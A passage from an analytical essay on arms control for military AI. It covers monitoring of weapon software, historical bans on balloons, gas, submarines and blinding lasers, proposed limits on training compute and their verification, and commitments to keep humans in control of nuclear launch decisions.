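### Monitoring updates and fixing functions in hardware

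Lamberth and Scharre suggest two possible remedies, but they consider inspections a weak option unless states can find a reliable way to handle rapid updates.

The first is continuous monitoring. States would fit weapons with devices that alert inspectors to any change in the software. Such a device might calculate a short digital fingerprint of the program, which would change if anyone altered even one character. Inspectors could compare fingerprints without reading the program, so they would learn fewer military secrets than in a full inspection.

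A fingerprint shows that the software has changed, but not how. Armies update software for many innocent reasons, such as repairing a security flaw or teaching a drone to recognise a new type of decoy. If inspectors investigated every alert, they would repeatedly have to ask to see the program, which would bring back the secrecy problem. If they let most alerts pass, they could easily miss an update that removed the approval step.

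Lamberth and Scharre also warn that monitoring could make a crisis worse. An army might improve its software on the eve of a conflict and set off an alert that other states took as proof of cheating. This is likely to recur, because armies have most reason to update their weapons when they think they may soon have to fight. Commanders would also worry that a device reporting from every drone could help an enemy locate the drones. Few armies would leave it on during a war, and turning it off would itself look like a violation.

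The other remedy is to put the permitted function into hardware that software can't alter. Lamberth and Scharre mention read-only memory and chips designed for one specific task. In the example, the army could build the warhead's arming circuit to work only after receiving a coded approval from the operator's console. Updating the rest of the drone would not bypass the circuit. Technicians would have to open all 5,000 drones and replace a part, which would take longer and leave evidence for inspectors to find. American nuclear weapons have had electronic locks since the 1960s, so the general idea is feasible. But the United States installed them to keep control of its own weapons and didn't have to prove to a rival that they worked.

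Fixed hardware also has drawbacks. Engineers can't use an update to fix a flaw in the circuit. The drone also becomes useless when jamming blocks the approval, which is why the army wanted to change it. And a factory that makes cheap drones by the thousand could make another batch without the circuit and hide that batch from inspectors.

The circuit also can't check that a person sent an approval, only that it came from the right console. Without altering any drone, the army could install a program on the console that approved each target as soon as it appeared. Inspectors would then have to monitor the consoles too, and any computer connected to them.

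The arrangement might work better for a large uncrewed bomber than for small drones. An air force would own far fewer bombers, each would take much longer to build, and inspectors could examine the aircraft and its control room together. The inspectors would still need to return often enough to notice a replaced circuit. The air force would also have to accept a bomber that could not complete its mission if it lost contact with the ground.

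## Have states ever prohibited uses of a general-purpose technology in advance?

Governments have tried to limit military uses of other fast-moving technologies early, though few are as easy to change as software. Around the start of the twentieth century, they tried with aircraft, industrial chemistry and submarines, and mostly failed. Later bans covering lasers, weather modification, microbes and poisonous chemicals have held better, though several came after armies had already used the weapons.

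### Closing the air in 1899

In December 1898 the Russian government proposed that a peace conference at The Hague discuss a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Armies had used balloons on a small scale, and the Wright brothers would not fly until 1903. The delegates agreed to the ban in July 1899, but only for five years. According to the text in the ICRC's treaty database, it covered balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature".

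Those words made the ban resemble a place-based treaty. Although it restricted a young technology, it also covered whatever might replace the balloon, so it closed the air as a place to attack from. Shells could still fly through the air, much as missiles may cross space under the Outer Space Treaty. The air would also have scored well on the four tests in 1899. An army knew whether it was dropping a bomb from above, its enemy would almost certainly notice, and no country's defence depended on bombing from balloons.

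The 1899 ban on dropping projectiles from balloons lapsed because states expected to want the weapon later. Balloons were too inaccurate to make good bombers, and the delegates limited the ban to five years because they thought a steerable, more accurate balloon would soon exist. The ban expired on 4 September 1905. By the second Hague conference, in 1907, progress in flight had made the great powers more reserved about such a ban, according to a note on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*.

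In 1907 the *Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* renewed the ban until the close of a third peace conference. That conference never met, so the ban is formally still in force. But Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. Britain had refused to ratify the first version and now feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and stayed out. The ban applied only in wars between its parties, and it stopped applying if a non-party joined the war. In August 1914 a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. Neither declaration bound Germany at the time, because the first had expired and Germany had never joined the second, although Scharre and Lamberth describe the bombing as happening despite the Hague prohibitions.

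A permanent ban might not have worked much better, since the 1899 text let any state leave with a year's notice. The air was about as empty of bombers in 1899 as orbit was of bombs in 1967, but bombing from aircraft became extremely valuable, whereas a bomb in orbit never offered much that a ground-based missile could not. A domain can pass all four tests when states sign the treaty and still reopen if the weapon turns out to be valuable.

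### Forecasts that went wrong

Lamberth and Scharre blame many of the industrial-age failures on bad forecasts. European governments correctly expected the new weapons to cause great suffering, but they misjudged how armies would use them.

The 1899 conference also banned projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Nobody had made such shells yet, and the American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, objected that nobody could therefore prove them inhumane. The drafters assumed that gas would arrive in a shell. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French soldiers. When France and Britain protested, Germany answered that the ban covered only projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth accept this as technically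 correct but add that Germany had already fired gas shells twice, to no effect.

The loophole probably mattered less than it appears to, because both sides were soon firing gas from artillery, which the declaration plainly forbade. A better definition would have removed Germany's excuse, but Germany would still have wanted to break the stalemate with a weapon whose value nobody knew. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than one per cent of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome. Scharre and Lamberth think this experience helps explain why the main powers hardly used gas against one another in the Second World War.

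In 1907 the delegates took an existing rule that forbade armies to bombard undefended towns and extended it to aircraft by adding the words "by whatever means". The rule made sense on the ground, where an army could march into an undefended town and had no need to shell it. But an aircraft can't occupy a town, and for decades guns on the ground could do little to stop bombers, so a city that legally counted as defended could be almost helpless against them. When Germany bombed Warsaw in 1939, it argued that the city had defences.

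Russia proposed banning submarines altogether in 1899, but the conference voted this down. Many delegates thought submarines would only ever defend coasts, and few imagined them hunting merchant ships far out at sea. Submarines that did so were subject to a much older rule, which required a warship to stop and search an enemy merchant ship and bring its crew to safety before sinking it. Submarines struggled to follow this rule because surfacing to give a warning removed their main protection, and they had no room for a captured crew. German submarines mostly kept to the rule in 1914, but Britain had begun arming its merchant ships the year before, and it told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In January 1917 Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare.

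Governments wrote the old rule into a new agreement in 1936, when every navy already knew how submarines fought, so bad forecasting can't explain why the rule then failed. No major naval power kept it in the Second World War, according to Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Watts draws on the military lawyer Hays Parks, who thought the rule's supporters had never been entirely sincere. After failing to get submarines abolished, Britain backed a humanitarian rule that would have made them nearly useless. On this account, the rule failed because submarines were too effective to give up.

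An earlier agreement about bullets has held only in part. In 1868 states banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams, because the Russian army had developed a bullet that could explode inside a human body. The weight limit is now out of date, since armies regularly fire lighter explosive ammunition at vehicles and equipment. But the ban's purpose still influences armies, which have mostly avoided bullets meant to explode inside people.

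### Banning a purpose

Later drafters defined the prohibited weapons by their purpose. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It sets no limit on a laser's power or wavelength. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these occasionally blind someone.

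States would probably not have agreed to the protocol without that exception. Lasers already had uses in surgery, manufacturing and telecommunications, so they were arguably a general-purpose technology. *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), a paper by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, collects what governments said at the time. Japan wanted to protect the use of lasers for guidance and measurement, and the United States wanted to protect their use for targeting and for disrupting enemy sensors. Even Sweden, which had campaigned for the ban, said that no modern army could accept limits on laser technology as such, and that its own army would not.

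The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention covers a much vaguer set of techniques. Its parties may not make "military or any other hostile use" of methods that alter the environment if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". A government may seed clouds to water its crops, but not to cause large-scale flooding in another party's territory. The ban was only partly preemptive, because American aircraft had already seeded clouds over Laos from 1967 to 1972 to muddy supply routes. The more ambitious methods that worried negotiators, such as setting off earthquakes or steering hurricanes, did not exist and still don't.

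The conventions on biological and chemical weapons similarly define what they ban by its purpose. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states may not develop or keep microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the types and quantities must fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It lets a water company own chlorine but closes the kind of gap that Germany used at Ypres, because an army may not use the gas as a weapon whether it comes in a shell or a canister. The ban also covers a new nerve agent invented for war, even if the agent appears on no list.

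The drawback of prohibiting a purpose is that inspectors have to infer it from other evidence. Chemical inspectors can use quantity, since a laboratory testing gas masks needs grams of nerve agent and an army needs tonnes. The Chemical Weapons Convention supplements its broad definition with lists of dangerous chemicals, requires states to declare what they hold and gives an international organisation the power to inspect. By 2023 that organisation had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. The system did not catch everything, since Syria used chemical weapons even after joining the convention.

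Quantity is less informative in biology, because a laboratory can grow a small culture into a large one within days. The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union kept building a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk outbreak on contaminated meat. The environmental convention has no inspectors either, and a government accused of causing a flood could say the flood was natural.

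Evidence that a laser was meant to blind people would come mainly from the casualties. A rangefinder might blind one soldier by accident, but dozens of soldiers with the same retinal burns after one battle would be much harder to explain that way. States also have less to verify in peacetime, because the protocol doesn't forbid them to build blinding lasers.

AI would be even harder to inspect, because algorithms leave few physical traces, as Lena Trabucco, a researcher in military law, points out in an essay for the Hoover Institution. The purpose to be banned is also harder to isolate. Drafters could ban lasers designed to blind people permanently without banning those that measure distance, because the two purposes are separate. But an autonomous weapon usually has the same purpose as a weapon with a human operator, which is to destroy a military target. A definition based on purpose won't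 separate the two unless states specify a narrower one.

### The argument over blinding lasers

Human Rights Watch nonetheless presented the laser protocol as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons. It argued that both weapons offended public conscience, endangered civilians and raised doubts about whether existing law was enough. It also stressed that both would spread. In the 1990s the ICRC had warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Its experts expected rich countries to keep any advantage for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch believes this reasoning helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

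The legal scholar Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied the same month. She combined eight traits that she had found in successful bans with the criteria that Watts had identified, and arrived at 12 conditions that favour a ban:

- The weapon is ineffective, armies have other ways to do the same job, it resembles familiar weapons, and states have regulated it or something like it before.
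- Armed forces have not yet integrated it, and it is unlikely to disrupt society or the military balance.
- It causes needless injury, it is inherently indiscriminate, and it is notorious enough to rouse the public.
- States are committed to regulating it, the ban is clear and narrow, and others can identify violations.

Crootof thought autonomous weapons clearly met only one of these conditions, public campaigning. Armies were already using such weapons, which were uniquely effective where a person could not survive or could not react fast enough. She also thought that the scope of a ban was unclear and that violations would be very hard to detect. Blinding lasers met most of the conditions. States understood exactly what they were giving up, and they could still use dazzlers, which blind people only temporarily and which American forces later used in Iraq.

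Watts has six criteria: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, disruptiveness, notoriety and "medical compatibility", which means whether army doctors can treat the wounds with their usual methods. States more readily ban weapons that cause wounds those methods can't treat, and doctors had no cure for eyes destroyed by lasers.

Watts's account of effectiveness is the part of his work most useful for thinking about AI. He argues that weapons are especially hard to ban when they let an army reach targets it could not reach before, as aircraft and submarines did. A laser can hit only targets in its line of sight, which a rifle could already reach. Crootof describes autonomous weapons as primarily delivery systems, which puts them closer to aircraft than to lasers. A drone that can keep hunting targets after the enemy jams its radio link provides the kind of access Watts has in mind.

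Autonomous weapons also don't cause a distinctive kind of wound. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* notes that the laser ban rested specifically on the unnecessary suffering of combatants. But a grenade fragment does the same damage whether a person or a program chose the target. Campaigners therefore have to object to how the target was chosen, which doctors can't determine from the injuries.

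Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this criticism. It conceded that blinding lasers were one type of weapon and would not have changed warfare much, whereas autonomous weapons were a broad class that might revolutionise it, but concluded that this made a ban more urgent. Crootof replied that these differences were the reason to expect states to refuse. The two positions are compatible, because a ban can be both urgent and unlikely. Crootof's forecast has held up better so far. *Autonomous weapons* (Watts, 2016) also forecast that states would be unlikely to agree to a specific treaty in the immediate future, especially because they were uncertain how effective the weapons would be. The CCW still has no protocol on autonomous weapons, which fits both forecasts, but its consensus rule makes this weaker evidence for them.

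The list of 12 conditions has weaknesses as a forecasting tool. Few bans have succeeded, and both scholars chose their factors already knowing which bans had worked. Crootof's list doesn't weight its factors, so it can't predict what happens when they conflict. Most states eventually banned landmines, for example, despite their usefulness and wide deployment. Watts himself doubts that not having deployed a weapon makes states accept a ban on it, since they seldom deploy weapons that obviously break the law.

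Crootof's objections also apply mainly to a ban on the whole class of autonomous weapons. A ban on all military lasers would have failed too, as Sweden recognised. Campaigners succeeded by seeking to ban only one use, which armies could do without. Her objections do not settle whether armies could also do without some use of AI.

### What the lasting bans have in common

Low military value is the most consistent feature of the banned uses, as Lamberth and Scharre's framework would suggest. Blinding lasers were no more effective than other weapons a soldier could aim directly, gas had disappointed First World War generals, and hardly anyone knew how to use the weather as a dependable weapon. This makes it difficult to tell how much the bans achieved, and the environmental convention may have prevented very little.

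The evidence that the laser protocol made a difference is stronger, because some governments and companies did want the weapon. Watts cites reports that the US Army had at least ten laser systems in development in 1995, though he thinks these were mainly for disrupting optical sensors. Human Rights Watch reported that China and the United States were developing lasers to damage eyesight. Sellers were advertising two types of laser that could be used against people. The Pentagon reversed its policy and cancelled its research programme shortly before the negotiations. No state, inside or outside the protocol, is known to have used a blinding laser in war since then.

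Bans were easier to accept when armies had substitutes. Armies that gave up blinding lasers still had dazzlers and rifles, and those that gave up gas still had high explosive, which was often better. When Britain prepared for a German invasion in the Second World War, its planners expected ordinary bombs to work better than gas against troops landing on the beaches. But a navy that wanted to cut off an island's supplies had no comparable substitute for submarines.

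A ban is easier to sustain when the weapon's effects are recognisable. Doctors can identify a gas casualty or a laser burn on the retina. The bans on biological and environmental weapons have lasted even though disease outbreaks and floods can have natural causes. But a ban can last while states violate it, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. When a weapon's effects are ambiguous, a ban depends more on states not wanting the weapon.

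Each of the lasting bans also forbade one purpose in all circumstances and left the technology's other uses alone. The submarine rule, by contrast, let a navy sink a merchant ship if it followed a certain procedure, and captains had strong reason to skip the procedure when following it endangered them.

Of these cases, only the laser protocol both banned a weapon with a narrow purpose, low value, ready substitutes and a recognisable effect, and was clearly adopted before any army had fielded it. It is good evidence that states can prohibit one use of a general-purpose technology in advance, but it is a single case, and states gave up little. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post in Just Security, criticises the law for forbidding a laser designed to blind a soldier permanently while permitting one that burns him to death.

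## Can data centres and chips give AI a place that can be closed?

AI software has no fixed location, but the computers used to train the most capable models do. To train such a model, a developer runs vast amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and the chips need buildings, cooling and electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the largest sites would use about as much power as the world's most power-hungry aluminium smelters. OpenAI planned 1,200 megawatts for its data centre in Abilene, Texas, and xAI planned 1,500 for one in Memphis.

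The chips also come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes an industry in which one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that goes with them.

The United States has already used this concentration to its advantage. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, including chips that foreign factories made with American equipment. Lamberth and Scharre thought that chip controls could work even if some chips got through, because a developer needs so many. They also warned that the American rules gave manufacturers a reason to remove American technology from their equipment. But one country uses export controls to hold back another, whereas a prohibition would have to bind both.

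Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, might give governments a physical place to close to military activity, as Antarctica did. Governments can't physically close off an algorithm, but they could station inspectors in the data centres where developers train the largest models.

### How an agreement on compute would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody has built such a system, so the ban would come in advance. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will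 to adopt the treaty.

They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit the amount of arithmetic that goes into training, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The agreement would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments declare their chips and sites. Within 120 days, each finds every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and brings it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
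2. Inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. A factory that they can't monitor has to stop making AI chips.
3. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or put more than 10²³ into further training of an existing one. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ must submit its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve. Smaller runs are free of oversight.
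4. Inspectors monitor the declared chips with cameras and with measurements of power use and network traffic. They can also repeat a piece of declared work to see whether the result matches. If they can't establish what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.
5. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers help to find undeclared sites, and governments can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious one. A council that at first consists only of the United States and China approves these inspections.

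The limit on unregistered clusters fits the limits on training. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a legal, unregistered cluster could therefore easily train a small model, but training a forbidden one would take years.

This gives the agreement a unit that engineers can count, the operation, and a recognisable event, the start of a large training run. The seabed negotiators had a countable unit in the mile, but the talks on autonomous weapons have no equivalent. Still, no particular number of operations is an obvious limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that cap training, and the caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues describe their own figures as guesses that they expect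 to revise. Unlike the boundary at the sixtieth parallel, their thresholds need an emergency procedure, which would let the head of the agreement's technical body change one at once for up to 30 days.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

Nuclear treaties provide the longest experience of inspecting a dual-use industry. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system that states widely adopted has had no known major failure. Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, a company that an AI treaty would restrict.

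Weaker systems came first, and some failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, was good at monitoring sites that governments had declared. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under full safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities that inspectors missed. Iraq hid part of its programme in buildings next to declared ones, and other governments only learned how close it had come to a bomb after defeating it in the 1991 Gulf War. The negotiators of the original system had partly relied on intelligence agencies to find secret plants. After the discoveries in Iraq, dozens of states gave the IAEA wider powers to look for such plants.

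Baker recommends two preparations for AI. One is to develop ways of checking chips without exposing the work they are doing. Similarly, under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on an opened missile while a soft cover hid their design. The other preparation is to start with a partial system and expand it, as the IAEA did, beginning with research reactors and taking decades to reach undeclared sites. Baker thinks that with both in place, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. That depends on technology that engineers still have to perfect. The nuclear record is also less impressive than it sounds, because hardly any state is known to have tried to cheat the strongest systems.

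Undeclared sites look like the weak point for chips as well. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above ten megawatts but missed all four below that. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooler found on hospitals and hotels. Even 100 chips, which fit in a shipping container, would exceed the draft agreement's limit of 16.

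The figure of 10,000 comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but it holds only if nobody is hiding anything. If a government were hiding chips, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They estimate that public information cannot identify the owners of about a million of the world's 20 million leading AI chips.

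For small clusters, the agreement would depend heavily on sales records, whistleblowers and each country's own police. These should work reasonably well against a company deceiving its government, but they are much less useful when the government itself is cheating, as Iraq's was.

### Secrecy and doubt

Better instruments may not resolve disagreements over verification. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept rather than on science. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

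Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks AI would make this problem self-reinforcing. To check that a training run stayed under a limit, inspectors may need to know how many chips a site has, how they connect and what they are working on. The same information could show a rival how quickly the inspected country can expand its computing in a crisis, and which sites serve its armed forces. The country therefore withholds some of it, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying. AI speeds up the cycle by helping analysts extract more secrets from the same records, including records stored years earlier.

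Daley's remedy is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else inspectors might learn, and to let the inspected country check what they took away. Engineers are working on parts of this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a declared data centre and the outside world to provide raw evidence of how its owner used the chips. The method doesn't cover undeclared chips. Daley expects such measures to slow the cycle but not break it.

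The nuclear record suggests that the cycle can also run in the other direction. Washington and Moscow relied on satellites and other intelligence before they accepted missile inspections, which they tried on intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker thinks experience with limited inspections made stronger ones easier to accept. But inspectors at a missile base were looking at weapons, whereas a data centre may hold a company's most valuable research alongside military work. Vaynman and Volpe's theory suggests that this mixture would cause trouble for inspections.

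Article VII of the draft agreement suggests that, to protect secrets, foreign inspectors could have less physical access to facilities that matter for national security, with more automated checks to compensate. Armed forces would probably insist on something like this, but inspectors would then see less of the sites that rivals most want to know about.

### Getting the same ability from less training

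Even if inspectors could find every cluster and read every log, a limit on training would restrict a model's abilities only as long as those abilities required a lot of training.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ operations in 2025 would take fewer than 10²² a little over four years later, so its developer wouldn't have to report it to anyone. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which would make the restriction easier to enforce, but ideas are much harder to locate than data centres. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress, whatever its source, has recently sped up.

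Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Extra computation during use can make these models more capable without a new training run. Daley therefore regards training computation as a good warning sign for now, but not a permanent one. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. After another year of rapid progress, that assumption already looks dated. Scher and colleagues warned that if more dangerous models appeared before an agreement did, governments would have to control use as well, which would require more invasive monitoring.

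A developer may not need a single large site either. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a paper from the same institute as the draft, concludes that training spread across many sites could defeat the draft's limit on unregistered clusters, and that the registration rules need tightening. However, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest models trained over the ordinary internet had used about a thousandth of the computation of the leading models. The computation used by these projects was growing twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, but Epoch AI doubted that they would gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Even so, the largest had already used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, enough to require approval under the draft.

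Existing models are even harder to deal with. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so Lamberth and Scharre argued in 2023 that controlling chips works poorly once anyone can download the finished model. They noted that open equivalents of OpenAI's text model GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E appeared within about 15 months. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them released openly. The draft doesn't try to recall these models and forbids only large modifications to them. States closed orbit to bombs before any were there, whereas an agreement on compute would leave many capable models in circulation.

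### A limit on ability, not on military use

*The Antarctic Treaty* lets both scientists and soldiers work in Antarctica but restricts what they may do there. A limit on compute instead applies to the size of a training run, whatever its purpose. A company that used more than 10²⁴ operations to train an office assistant would break the draft agreement, just as an army would, unless it had obtained one of the exceptions for safe applications.

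An army could train a model to recognise tanks without breaking any of these limits. If the work took fewer than 10²² operations, the army could use 16 H100s for a week, and neither the chips nor the training run would need to be registered. It could also adapt somebody else's open model. Scher and colleagues are trying to prevent superintelligence, and a drone that picks its own targets can fall far short of that. They want to leave narrower uses of AI alone, and their draft even encourages research into robots for specific tasks.

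Inspectors couldn't easily turn the agreement into a ban on military uses, because the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and weapons programmes. Governments could ask the companies that rent out computing power to check their customers, much as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses this comparison and notes its main limitation, that an organisation with its own chips doesn't go through any such company. Many armed forces have their own data centres.

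A limit on training would still affect armies indirectly. If a future military system, such as software that plans and directs a whole campaign, needed a general model much more capable than any that exists, the limit could delay it along with its civilian counterparts. Governments might consider the delay worthwhile, but they would have to restrict a large part of the civilian industry to achieve it. The limit would have little effect on the drones that campaigners most want to ban, because their software can be small enough to run on the drone itself.

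## Does AI control of nuclear launch resemble a closable domain?

A government could hand control of its nuclear weapons to software without training a large model, so limits on compute would do little to prevent it. In the 1980s, Soviet engineers built much of what such a system would need, using sensors, radio links and simple rules. States that want to rule it out need to ban letting a machine decide to launch, rather than restrict the underlying technology. Diplomats and researchers often name launch control as the military use of AI that rivals could most easily give up in advance.

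### The launch decision and the machinery around it

Armed forces use the term "nuclear command, control and communications" for a system that includes the satellites and radars that watch for missiles, the networks that carry warnings and orders, the software for planning strikes, and the procedures by which a leader gives an order and crews carry it out. Computers have processed warning data since the early 1960s. A ban on AI anywhere in this system would be as hard to define as a general ban on AI.

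Newer forms of AI are also moving into nuclear command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme to link sensors and commanders across the armed services. AI is central to the part of the plan called "make sense", in which software sorts incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The plan would also connect nuclear command to this network. The president would still make the launch decision, but software might increasingly determine what the president sees beforehand. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that he wanted AI to help commanders decide but that it must never decide for them.

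No state is known to have given modern AI the launch decision itself, so a ban on that alone could still come in advance.

### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France promised in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed no agreement, and neither commitment is legally binding.

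Biden and Xi's promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would allow software to do all the detecting, assessing and recommending beforehand. The three Western governments also covered the actions that inform a decision, which would seem to include judging whether a warning is real. But they did not say how much human involvement is enough, and an officer who merely passes on a computer's conclusion is in some sense involved.

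In December 2024 the US Congress put a related principle into its annual defence law, making it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This policy statement is weaker than a prohibition because it carries no penalty and cuts off no money. Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House had proposed a stronger bill in April 2023. It would have forbidden spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass during that Congress.

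Mexico took the matter to the United Nations in 2025. The resulting General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is not binding, but it demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed governments to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The demand covers much more than the launch decision, though it allows AI elsewhere in these systems as long as people oversee it.

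The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft at the end of October 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, the vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the opponents were Argentina, Britain, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, points out that no nuclear-armed state voted for it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six voted against. Neither China nor the United States supported the resolution, even though it takes note of the Biden–Xi statement.

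France explained three of the opposing votes in its *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of France, Britain and the United States. It argued that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and repeated the three governments' promise of human control. Their votes are therefore poor evidence that they want automated launch. The objection has some basis, because the resolution mentions how AI might help with disarmament but not how it might improve warning systems. Still, it is a small complaint for governments that already accept the central principle, and they probably also disliked having the Assembly set rules for their nuclear command.

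The United States made a much broader objection to a second resolution, on military AI in general. The American delegation warned that the measure could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

Some supporters worried instead that requiring a person to order a launch could appear to accept launches that a person does order. Zimbabwe (2025) said it had voted for human control, but not "as a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons". The resolution's drafters tried to prevent this reading by repeating that the rule applies only until nuclear weapons are gone.

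At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026). All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The channel could help after a false alarm, but it doesn't restrict what either country may automate.

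Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In a fuller quotation, he added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

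A nuclear launch is a major military action on any ordinary reading, so this understanding should cover everything in the 2024 statement and much more. It is also much vaguer than that statement, because Bessent was summarising a private conversation in a television interview, and "major" could exclude most drone strikes or very few. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent spoke on the same Friday that delegates in Geneva were weakening the mandate on autonomous weapons. The Trump administration seems more willing to state a principle alongside China than to negotiate a treaty containing it.

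### How the launch decision resembles a closed place

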